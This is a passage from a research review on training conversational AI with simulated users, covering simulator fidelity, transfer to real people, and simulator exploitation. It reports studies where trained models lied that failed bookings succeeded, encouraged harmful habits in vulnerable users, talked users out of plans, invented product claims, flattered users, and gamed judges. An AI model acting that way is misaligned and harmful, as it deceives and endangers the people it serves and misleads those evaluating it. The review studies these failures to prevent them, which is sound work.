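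Work on controlling physical systems has the same requirement. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes an iterative method that finds a near-optimal policy even if no available model matches the real system exactly. The guarantee requires a model with low error and a good exploration distribution, meaning data from the situations a good policy would encounter. Ross and Bagnell demonstrated the method on a helicopter control problem.

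For conversations, Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulation from some point in a real conversation and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to accumulate. But the assistant then can't learn moves whose benefits appear only later. If trust takes ten turns to return after the assistant apologizes for a broken promise, a two-turn simulation ends too early to show the apology's effect. The researchers also suggest letting people talk to the new assistant from time to time and retraining the simulator on those conversations, which requires some of the collection of human data that simulation was meant to avoid.

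### The same training with different simulators

Suh and colleagues also carried out the most informative experiment so far on whether the choice of simulator matters to real people. They trained several copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same algorithm, judges and scoring criteria. Only the simulated user differed. All the simulators in the main comparison were versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model:

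- The first played a user from a prompt and wrote every message itself.
- The second had the same prompt, but each conversation opened with a real user's first message.
- The third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos.
- The fourth was a fine-tuned simulator that had learned from the user side of WildChat. It also started from real first messages.

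They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chats. The assistant writes only the last reply in each, and language models check it against a list of about eleven requirements:

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing, real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
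| Role-playing, real first message and persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Training the assistant with the fine-tuned simulator instead of the simplest role-playing one helped most with creative writing (12.9 percentage points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). It made no significant difference in math or programming. This suggests that the fine-tuned simulator improved how the assistant responded to what users wanted but did little to change its ability to solve problems.

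For the human test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or other creative piece, or a personal statement. At each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply. With ties counted as half a win, these were the results:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% confidence interval |
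|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Fine-tuned vs. role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward in simulation considerably but made no detectable difference to people. Training with the fine-tuned simulator did carry over, but the effect was modest, and people still preferred the other assistant's reply roughly four times in ten. One participant found the better assistant "more personal and natural", while some others found its replies too long or too literary.

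The human evaluation compared the fine-tuned simulator with only the simplest role-playing one, which also invented its own first messages. On WildBench, real first messages alone accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 points between the two, so some of the human preference may come from more realistic opening requests. Role-playing simulators can still be useful. CollabLLM, from which Suh and colleagues took the prompt, improved real people's experience using a reward that also measured the finished document and the user's effort.

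Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write single replies at points taken from real WildChat conversations. On WildBench, it met 61.0% of the requirements, about the same as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any assistant trained with a role-playing simulator. WildBench favors this method because it also tests single replies to fixed conversations. In full simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply assistant. The human study didn't include the single-reply assistant, so it didn't test whether simulating the later turns adds anything to training on real conversations.

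### Changing the partner after training

Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test. Each assistant talked to all four simulators and to a fifth one, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations that mostly involved newer assistants. These are the judges' average scores out of 100:

| Tested with | Untrained | Role-playing | + real first message | + persona | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
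| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| + real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| + persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because cooperative simulators raise every assistant's score. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator came first in every row, even with role-playing users it had not encountered in training. The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator was almost level with it in the first row but about ten points behind in the last two, so, as in 2005, a difference that was clear with better simulators was hard to see with the weaker one.

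The cross-simulator test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, so it is a useful check before a human study. It was less reliable for measuring the size of the improvement. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on simple role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, but people preferred neither. The test used a different simulated partner but the same judges as training, so part of the 12-point gain may reflect what those judges score highly.

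When the user was the fine-tuned simulator, the lead of the assistant trained with it over one trained on role-play also grew as conversations got longer. With a role-playing user, the lead stayed about the same. This fits the idea that errors compound, but the averages for different lengths come from different conversations, and the long ones may have been harder. In the human study, the win rate also tended to rise with each turn, though there were too few decisions per turn to be sure.

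Larger models helped only when the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages. When the role-playing simulator used newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants trained with it met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, not significantly more than the 57.7% with the original model. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. A larger model that has learned from real users' messages predicts more accurately what they write, but without that training it may only become more fluent.

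None of these role-playing models was close to the best available, but *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with a much stronger one, GPT-5.5. The paper's 9-billion-parameter simulator was trained on human conversations and on users' own reports of why they wrote a message and what they thought of the reply. It was also trained in 13 kinds of realistic behavior, such as withholding a criterion or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it in eight environments did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5, and this held for all nine simulators that neither group had encountered in training. A strong general-purpose model is therefore not automatically a good training partner. However, people didn't test these agents, and the nine simulators could all have missed the same fault.

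Fine-tuning the simulator doesn't always give a large advantage. In a follow-up, Naous and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with smaller simulators and also tested it on WildBench. The assistant met 28.8% of the requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a prompted simulator and 40.6% with a fine-tuned one. Their own simulator, which writes hidden evaluations, raised this to 41.1–41.4%. The simulators ranked in the same order as in the earlier experiment, but training with the prompted simulator was enough to produce nearly all the improvement.

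Better prompts may also be enough to produce some transfer. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas, such as a distracted commuter and a skeptic who guards their privacy. They kept the versions of the program whose simulated users resembled real ones on 19 features and covered the range of real behavior. They trained one customer service agent on successful conversations with ordinary simulated users, and another on the same amount of data that also included the new personas.

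When 36 people had 239 chats with the two agents, the first solved 29.5% of the tasks and the second 36.4%. If each agent had about half the chats, the standard error of this difference is around six percentage points, so the overall success rates are weak evidence on their own. A comparison within tasks was more favorable to the second agent, with about twice the odds of success. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. This matters for how an agent treats people, because changing someone's order without their consent is wrong in itself. The participants saw a language model's suggestions for what to say next, so they behaved less spontaneously than real customers.

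### Why fidelity scores and training results disagree

The success of fine-tuned simulators seems to conflict with their results on fidelity tests. Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator produced the best assistant, but when Gul and colleagues tested that simulator, only 14.1% of its conversations were valid. UserLM, which was built in much the same way, scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below GPT-4o's 71.2.

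The answer depends partly on the task. The index comes from customer service, where the simulated customer has to follow long instructions and pass on exact details, and forgetting the order number makes the task impossible. Suh and colleagues gave their simulator only a short description of what the user wanted. If the simulator left out a preference, the assistant could ask or offer a draft, and the training was meant to teach it to do that. Gul and colleagues' validity test also depends on covering the task, and their simulator's lead over earlier ones grew from threefold to twelvefold on the most complex tasks.

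Fine-tuned simulators may suit customer service. Phan and colleagues had the same GPT-5.5 agent serve real and simulated customers. It succeeded with 63.6% of the real customers and with 82.4 to 84.4% of those played by three leading general-purpose models. With simulators built for the purpose, its success rate stayed within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real customers.

The tests also measure different properties. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators with real users on nine message features. Simulators that matched people in meaning, message length and when they ended a conversation tended to train better assistants, while matching word length or capitalization made no such difference. An index that weights all such features equally can therefore misrank simulators for training. A simulator may also match people's style perfectly and still make the wrong decision. *Simulated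 Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that paid participants in fidelity studies carry out a goal they were given, so comparing simulators with them can't show whether a simulated customer would decide to buy.

For training, the most important property of a simulated partner is probably how its reaction changes with the assistant's behavior. GRPO compares alternative replies, so a simulated user who is equally too generous toward all of them does no harm. Suppose real users object to 40% of bad replies and 10% of good ones, and that good and bad replies are equally common. Simulator A objects to 25% of both, which matches the real average but gives no information about which reply was better. Simulator B objects to 60% of bad replies and 30% of good ones. It is far too critical on average, but an assistant could still learn from it because it keeps the 30-point gap between bad and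 good replies.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones, using real conversations. It measures how much more often users object when the assistant challenges an opinion they have stated than when it endorses that opinion. The main GPT-based simulator changed its behavior far less than real users did and tended to repeat its request instead. Its objections depended more on whether the assistant was factually wrong than on whether the assistant disagreed with the user. It sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Another GPT simulator and two based on Claude behaved more like real users, and a prompt that limited what the simulator knew restored much of the missing reaction.

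An assistant learning to disagree tactfully would get poor practice from that first simulator, because contradicting the user hardly changes the reaction.

These explanations fit the evidence, but nobody has tested them together. Doing so would require scoring a set of simulators for fidelity, using each one to train an assistant on the same tasks, and having people try the resulting assistants.

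### From writing help to relationships

The results with real people so far concern writing help and customer service. The assistants in Suh and colleagues' study had at most 3 billion parameters, and a current leading model may already handle vague or impatient users so well that a better simulator would add little. Chopra and colleagues trained a larger agent, with 31 billion parameters, but used imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

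Participants in the writing study also chose the better of two replies at every turn, and both assistants then continued from the chosen reply, so nobody had a whole conversation with one assistant. If one assistant gave bad advice, the participant could pick the other's reply, and the first assistant never had to admit the mistake or regain the person's trust. The study measured which replies participants preferred, and flattery can also make people prefer a reply.

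In the SOTOPIA training studies, people at most read and rated the trained models' conversations, so it is untested whether a model that has learned to comfort or negotiate with simulated friends treats a real person any better. A suitable experiment would have people return to the same assistant over several weeks, let it make commitments, and record both whether it kept them and how people felt about the assistant.

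Longer relationships also require a much more accurate simulator. To keep the worst-case error within a tenth of the maximum reward, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as 0.05 for a conversation of five turns, but only about 0.002 for one of 100 turns, which two friends can exchange in an evening.

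## How do models exploit simulated partners, and what limits it?

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so if a simulated friend forgives every apology, the policy learns that any apology works. *Simulator exploitation* means gaining reward through such a quirk of the simulated partner or the judge, without treating people any better. It fails with real people when they don't share the quirk. If the policy instead learns to use a weakness that people do have, such as believing claims they can't check, it will succeed with them too.

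Suppose the policy plays someone who missed a friend's birthday dinner. These invented ratings show how well the friend takes three possible replies:

| Reply | Simulator that forgives everything | Realistic simulator | Real friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line "sorry" | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| An honest apology and a new date | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| A false story about a family emergency | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The forgiving simulator gives the policy no reason to write more than one line. The realistic simulator fixes this, but the lie now earns a higher reward than the honest apology, because the simulated friend believes it as a real friend would. More realism can therefore make deception worse. To discourage the lie, the reward must depend on something besides the friend's reaction, such as whether the story is true.

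### Habits that work only in simulation

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested how a simulator's predictability affects exploitation. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model twice as a customer service agent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer both times. Only the simulator's *temperature* differed, a setting that controls how much chance enters into its choice of words. If a model gives word $i$ the score $z_i$, it picks that word with probability

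$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1.0 have probabilities of about 98% and 2% at 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore reacts in nearly the same way whenever the agent says the same thing.

The agent trained at 0.1 earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than the agent trained at 1.0. Its test scores also stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the 0.1 agent's score on retail tasks peaked around training step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The 1.0 agent held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the 0.1 agent. A developer choosing by training reward alone would have picked the worse agent, and testing it with DeepSeek-V3.2 again wouldn't have exposed the problem.

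A program computed the reward in this experiment by comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so the agent couldn't gain anything by charming the customer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it learned phrasings that drew extra hints out of the simulator. That is plausible, but the scores would be much the same if the agent had only adapted to one simulated customer's way of talking. GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the agent would have performed with people.

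Longer training makes exploitation more likely because training selects for the simulator's mistakes. A simulator can be right on average and still badly wrong about the behavior that training settles on. Suppose a hundred ways of answering are equally good for people, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The answer it rates highest will be overrated by about 2.5 points on average, compared with about 1.5 points if there are only ten answers.

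A policy can exploit the judge in the same way even when it talks to a simulated partner. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy spoke with a simulated patient, played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, for up to four replies per conversation. The reward was the average of a reward model's scores for each reply. The policy learned to put several questions in one reply and to offer the patient ready-made options, as it had when trained on single replies. Someone in distress may well find three questions at once tiring, but the patient's reaction had no direct effect on the reward.

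### Weaknesses that people share

An early demonstration of the other danger comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, in four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
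| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking went through, or to cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Asks about a charged topic and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Williams and colleagues had one language model play the user and rate another model's replies from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up from the user and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the replying model on those labels, then repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model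 called the plan clever and advised watching the inventory so that nobody would notice.

A better simulator wouldn't have helped in the booking setting. Like the simulated user, a real customer couldn't see the tool's error message, so even a perfectly simulated customer would thank the assistant for a ticket that doesn't exist. In the therapy setting, the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the results show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are.

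A model may learn to exploit vulnerable users even when they are rare. Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into a vulnerable group, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group that preferred sound advice. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while treating the others appropriately.

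Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose vulnerable users rate a harmful reply 9 and a good one 5, while everyone else rates a harmful reply 2 and a good one 7. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies to everyone | 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 7 | 6.96 |
| Harmful replies to everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 | 2.14 |
| Harmful replies to vulnerable users only | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 7 | 7.04 |

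Harming every user gains the model four points with each vulnerable user (2% of the total) and loses five with each of the others, so it would raise the average score only if more than five in nine users were vulnerable. Harming only vulnerable users raises the average however few of them there are, provided the model can recognize them. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average gain is only 0.08 points, but thumbs-up labels can magnify it. If the top 6.25% of conversations count as positive examples and vulnerable users give the highest ratings, that 2% of users can supply almost a third of the positive examples.

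Recognition doesn't have to be perfect either. If $q$ is the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything the model has seen, a harmful reply raises the expected rating when

$$4q > 5(1-q), \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

When 2% of users are vulnerable, a clue must be more than 61 times as common among vulnerable users as among others to push $q$ that high. When half are vulnerable, 1.25 times is enough, so training with that proportion tolerates far more mistakes.

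In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, Williams and colleagues made the opening messages identical, so the model had to tell users apart by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. In another version, the profiles differed only in favorite color, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use that clue too, and faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullible people.

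Scores on public benchmarks for flattery and toxic language changed little after training, and often not at all. When 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. A benchmark can't reveal the behavior if it lacks the clue that triggers it. The model's written reasoning was little help either, since it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

No real users took part. Later evidence from El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, includes a test with people, although their models wrote single messages instead of holding conversations. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated readers with different personas chose between two messages, and the model trained on the majority's favorite. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict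 what the readers had thought. These are the shares of messages that GPT-4o flagged before and after that version:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
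| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but most remained low. In one example, the untrained model didn't mention what a watch case was made of, while the trained one praised its soft silicone. The product description never mentions silicone, but a shopper reading the pitch couldn't know that.

People then compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. Simulated readers had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so what the model learned in simulation worked just as well on people. False claims can't have been the main reason, because misrepresentation rose by only about three pitches in a thousand, far too few to explain a result six points above an even split. Training probably made the pitches more appealing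 in several ways, most of them harmless. Because the readers' approval was the only goal, nothing in the training discouraged false claims.

### Models that suspect a staged conversation

A policy may also behave well with a simulated partner because it recognizes that the partner is simulated. Leading models now often write in their reasoning that a conversation might be a test. A model that behaves more carefully when a conversation seems to be a test will behave better in simulation than with people, even if it has found no weakness in the simulator.

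Training can create the same split. In the favorite-color experiment, the model learned to treat people differently based on one arbitrary detail. Simulated users differ from real ones in many such details. For example, they tend to write in polite, complete sentences and explain everything in their first message. If a policy is rewarded for patience only in conversations like these, it may not learn to be patient with someone who writes very short messages with typos.

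Realism does help here, because it removes the clues that the user is simulated. Switching to another simulator helps less, because the new one may look just as artificial. A more direct check is to compare how the policy continues real and simulated conversations that have reached a similar point, such as a user rejecting the second draft.

### More varied and more realistic partners

The remedy in the LOGIGEN experiment was variety, and raising the simulator's temperature is the easiest way to get it. The effect is limited, though, because a simulator that accepts every apology will mostly still do so at a higher temperature, only with different wording. Zeng and colleagues therefore also suggest using several models as the customer, with varied personas and users who interrupt or make mistakes. A cross-simulator test, like the one Yu and colleagues ran on SOTOPIA-RL, then shows whether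 a habit depends on one partner.

Making a simulated partner more difficult doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. In a comparison by Phan and colleagues, an agent did about 15 to 16 percentage points worse with customers played by two small, unmodified Qwen models than with real customers. A policy trained with such simulated customers might learn to cope with confusion that real people don't cause.

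Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, propose calibrating the simulator before training the policy. They fine-tune it to reproduce the user's side of existing conversations, then freeze it and let the policy practice with it for up to seven rounds. Their theoretical argument resembles the earlier bound on compounding errors, but gives each round its own error:

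$$\left|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}\right| \le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per round, and $\delta_i$ measures how much the simulator's reaction in round $i$ differs from a real user's. With seven rounds ($H = 7$), the weight on an error falls from seven for the first reaction to one for the last. A developer with limited human data should therefore get the first few reactions right before working on the later ones.

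The policy was a model with 4 billion parameters that helped users edit documents and solve math problems. For editing, the score was BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the final text matches a reference text:

| Training | Editing score | Tokens per editing task | Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| Replies to fixed, recorded conversations | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
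| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

After training with the prompted simulator, the policy was worse at editing than before training, and much wordier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simulated users who accept poor work or give away the answer, which the simulator can see. Calibrating the simulator reversed the damage. In math, the prompted simulator already produced most of the gain, and the remaining difference of 2.2 points is small compared with the variation between runs.

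However, these results mainly show that it helps to train a policy with a partner similar to the one it will face, not that calibration brings a simulator closer to people. Wang and colleagues describe the training data as human conversations, but a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in them. The same model played the user and judged the answers in the final test, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the user that the policy would meet there. Suh and colleagues provide better evidence that training with a similar partner helps. They fine-tuned a simulator on real users' messages, and people preferred the assistant trained with it.

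Calibrating a simulator on recorded conversations leaves another gap, because a policy in training tries behavior that the recordings don't contain. *ConvApparel* (2026), which covers shopping assistants, proposes testing a simulator with an assistant that behaves differently from the one in its training data. If a bad assistant replaces a good one, simulated users should become more frustrated, less satisfied and more critical, as real users do. Before training, a developer could use the same test to look for exploitable flaws, by checking whether the reward drops when an assistant apologizes without fixing anything or asks the same question four times. If the reward doesn't drop, the policy will probably learn that behavior too.

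Short simulations that start from real messages give the policy less room to steer its partner into unrealistic behavior. Starting from real first messages also improved the assistant in experiments by Suh and colleagues, which allowed at most five exchanges. But short conversations do not prevent deception, since the harmful habits in the study by Williams and colleagues developed within one or two turns.

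### Judges that screen the training data

When the reward depends on the user's reaction, training also needs a check that is independent of that reaction. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best.

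It backfired in the booking setting, where the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and instead began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of these nudges, even though it could see the tool's error message and had been told explicitly that hiding an error was deceptive.

Screening conversations with a judge can increase the share of manipulation that the judge tends to miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 conversations earn a thumbs up. In 60 the assistant lies about the booking, in 20 it nudges the user to drop the plan, and in 20 it is honest. If the judge removes 95% of the lies but only 20% of the nudges, 3 lies, 16 nudges and 20 honest conversations remain. The data now contains far fewer lies, but the share of nudges has risen from 20% to 41%. The next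 round of training then reinforces the lies and nudges that the judge missed.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge screened accurately and removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned from the borderline cases that remained and still consistently produced harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They improved the model's benchmark scores, which made it look safer than it was.

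One response is to update the checks as the policy changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* adds penalties for new tricks, such as stacked questions, as they appear during training, and reports that this also works in conversations with the simulated patient. The method can penalize only tricks that have already been detected, so it is better suited to recognizable habits than to well-placed omissions.

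Another response is to test models with a judge that was not used in training. Suh and colleagues trained with two judge models and tested with three different ones. The tricks that Gandhi and colleagues' models learned worked less well on such a judge. A separate judge helps find quirks of the training judge, but it doesn't help detect a trick that works on both, as the story about the family emergency might.

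When the facts are recorded, comparing them with what the assistant said is more reliable than asking a judge for an impression. If a booking fails, for example, a program can check whether the assistant reported the error. Checking only for a ticket wouldn't be enough, because there is no ticket whether or not the assistant lies. Much of what matters between friends goes unrecorded, so this method covers only part of relational behavior.

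### What a human check can detect

People are the natural test for simulator exploitation, because a habit that depends on a simulator's quirk should stop working with them. The difficulty is that the effects are often small. Suppose people compare replies from a trained and an untrained assistant, and the true win rate of the trained one is $p_1 = 0.55$. To tell this from $p_0 = 0.50$ with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level and an 80% chance of success (the test's *power*), a study needs

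$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{0.980+0.418}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent comparisons. A win rate of 60% would take only about 190, and one of 52.5% more than 3,100. With 100 comparisons, a study would usually miss a true win rate of 55%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that nothing had carried over to people.

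Several choices by the same person aren't independent, since someone who likes long replies will probably prefer them every time. If each person makes $m$ choices and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of choices is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With five choices each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the study needs about 1,400 choices from 280 people.

A larger study of the same kind won't find deception that works on people. El and Zou's 925 comparisons were enough to detect a win rate of 55%, and they made the trained model look successful. Participants chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy, but they couldn't know which claims were false. Finding the deception requires checking the claims against the product description, or asking buyers again after they have used the product. Similarly, a user whose booking failed will rate the assistant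 very differently after discovering the failure at the airport.

Averages also hide harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 people has a 13% chance of including none of them. Getting 780 comparisons from vulnerable users would require collecting about 39,000 from the general population. Recruiting vulnerable users directly would be far cheaper, but it would expose people with a gambling or drug problem to a model that may encourage it. Williams and colleagues cite such ethical problems and cost as reasons for not testing their models on real users. A safer option is to let the model talk to simulated users who show signs of vulnerability and have clinicians read the conversations, since clinicians can recognize harmful advice even when the simulated user is grateful for it.

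## Can reactions from simulated partners teach relational norms?

A partner can approve of being treated badly, as when a user is grateful for advice that may be bad. To teach a relational norm through reactions, training must reward keeping the norm more than breaking it, even when the partner would prefer that the model break it.

### What later reactions reveal

The argument for learning from reactions is that friends seldom state their norms, so people discover them through how others react. Suppose a woman drives a friend to the hospital, and that evening the friend sends her money for the gas. Close friends usually avoid keeping accounts, as Earp and colleagues note, so she may find the payment cold. She might still reply "thanks", and the damage might show only weeks later, when she hesitates to ask the friend for help with moving. A simulator can continue the story long enough to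 show outcomes that take time to appear, such as lost trust, repair after a quarrel and returned favors.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide the clearest evidence that waiting for consequences changes what a model learns. Their assistant advises a simulated shopper and can see a table of product features that the shopper can't. They measure the shopper's true benefit as follows:

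$$U = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the purchase doesn't meet the shopper's requirement},\\ 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing},\\ \dfrac{\text{cheapest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

A shopper who pays \$1,000 when a suitable television costs \$800 gets a true benefit of 0.8. Training the assistant on ratings that the simulated shopper gave right after the conversation raised satisfaction but lowered the true benefit below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper required.

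Liang and colleagues then simulated the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. This raised both satisfaction and true benefit, and the assistant now said that none of the televisions had 8K. In a study with real people, those who used the assistant trained this way also made better purchases and were more satisfied. Although it was trained only on shopping, the assistant gave more truthful answers to general questions too.

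The same idea could apply to friendship, with a simulated friend living through the month after a broken promise before saying how they feel about it. But while the shopping experiment has a table that shows whether the television is 8K, there is no comparable record of what would happen in a friendship. The simulator has to invent those events, and if the underlying model is biased toward forgiveness, the simulated friend will forgive the broken promise even when a real friend might not.

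### When the partner prefers the breach

Real people often reward treatment that makes them behave worse toward others. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people describe a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot affirmed what some participants had done about as often as leading commercial models did, and was less flattering to the rest.

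On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. This is stated willingness, so the experiment doesn't show how much the flattery reduced actual apologies. The same people trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its replies about 9% higher and said they were more inclined to use it again, so an accurate simulation of them would reward the flattery.

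Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily help, because the person who doesn't get the apology isn't in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues also report in the 2025 preprint of the study that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

People can also resent someone for doing the right thing. Suppose the policy plays Nina in SOTOPIA. Her friend Dana is ill and has told her so in confidence. Another friend, Omar, has noticed that Dana is avoiding him and asks Nina why. Nina's goal is to reassure him. If she keeps the secret, he stays worried and is a little annoyed with her. If she tells him, he is relieved and touched that she trusts him.

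The following scores are invented. Because SOTOPIA's scales have different ranges, each score is also rescaled so that the bottom of its scale is 0 and the top is 1:

| Dimension | Keeps the secret | Rescaled | Tells Omar | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion (0 to 10) | 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Relationship (−5 to 5) | −1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Social rules (−10 to 0) | 0 | 1.0 | −2 | 0.8 |
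| Sum | | 1.9 | | 2.4 |

Telling gains 0.4 on the goal and 0.3 on the relationship, and loses 0.2 on social rules. If social rules have weight $w$ and the other two dimensions have weight 1, telling wins whenever

$$0.4 + 0.3 > 0.2\,w, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w < 3.5.$$

Nina would therefore score higher by keeping quiet only if social rules counted more than 3.5 times as much as each of the other dimensions. SOTOPIA's separate score for secrets may not help Dana either, because it covers Nina's own secrets. In describing that score, Zhou and colleagues note that revealing a secret can build trust, and Nina builds trust with Omar this way at Dana's expense.

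SOTOPIA-RL's final reward averages goal completion, relationship and knowledge, and leaves out social rules. Yu and colleagues chose the relationship and knowledge scores because they helped models achieve their goals, so in this reward a good relationship is partly a means of achieving goals. The reward would not penalize telling Omar.

Their results don't show that such training makes models generally rude or dishonest. The social rules score on the full set of scenarios barely changed, from −0.06 after imitation to −0.08. The secrets score fell more, to −0.61 when the three rewards had equal weight and to between −0.74 and −1.31 when one counted double, depending on which one. But training on the relationship reward alone left the secrets score at −0.03, so training a model to please its partner can't explain the leaks by itself.

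### Would Dana's reaction fix the reward?

Someone who favors learning from consequences could answer that Nina's episode ends too soon. Dana may find out later and stop confiding in her. If that lowers Nina's reward by 0.2 in every later episode, she loses 0.8 over four episodes, which is more than the 0.7 she gained by telling Omar when the reward included no social rules.

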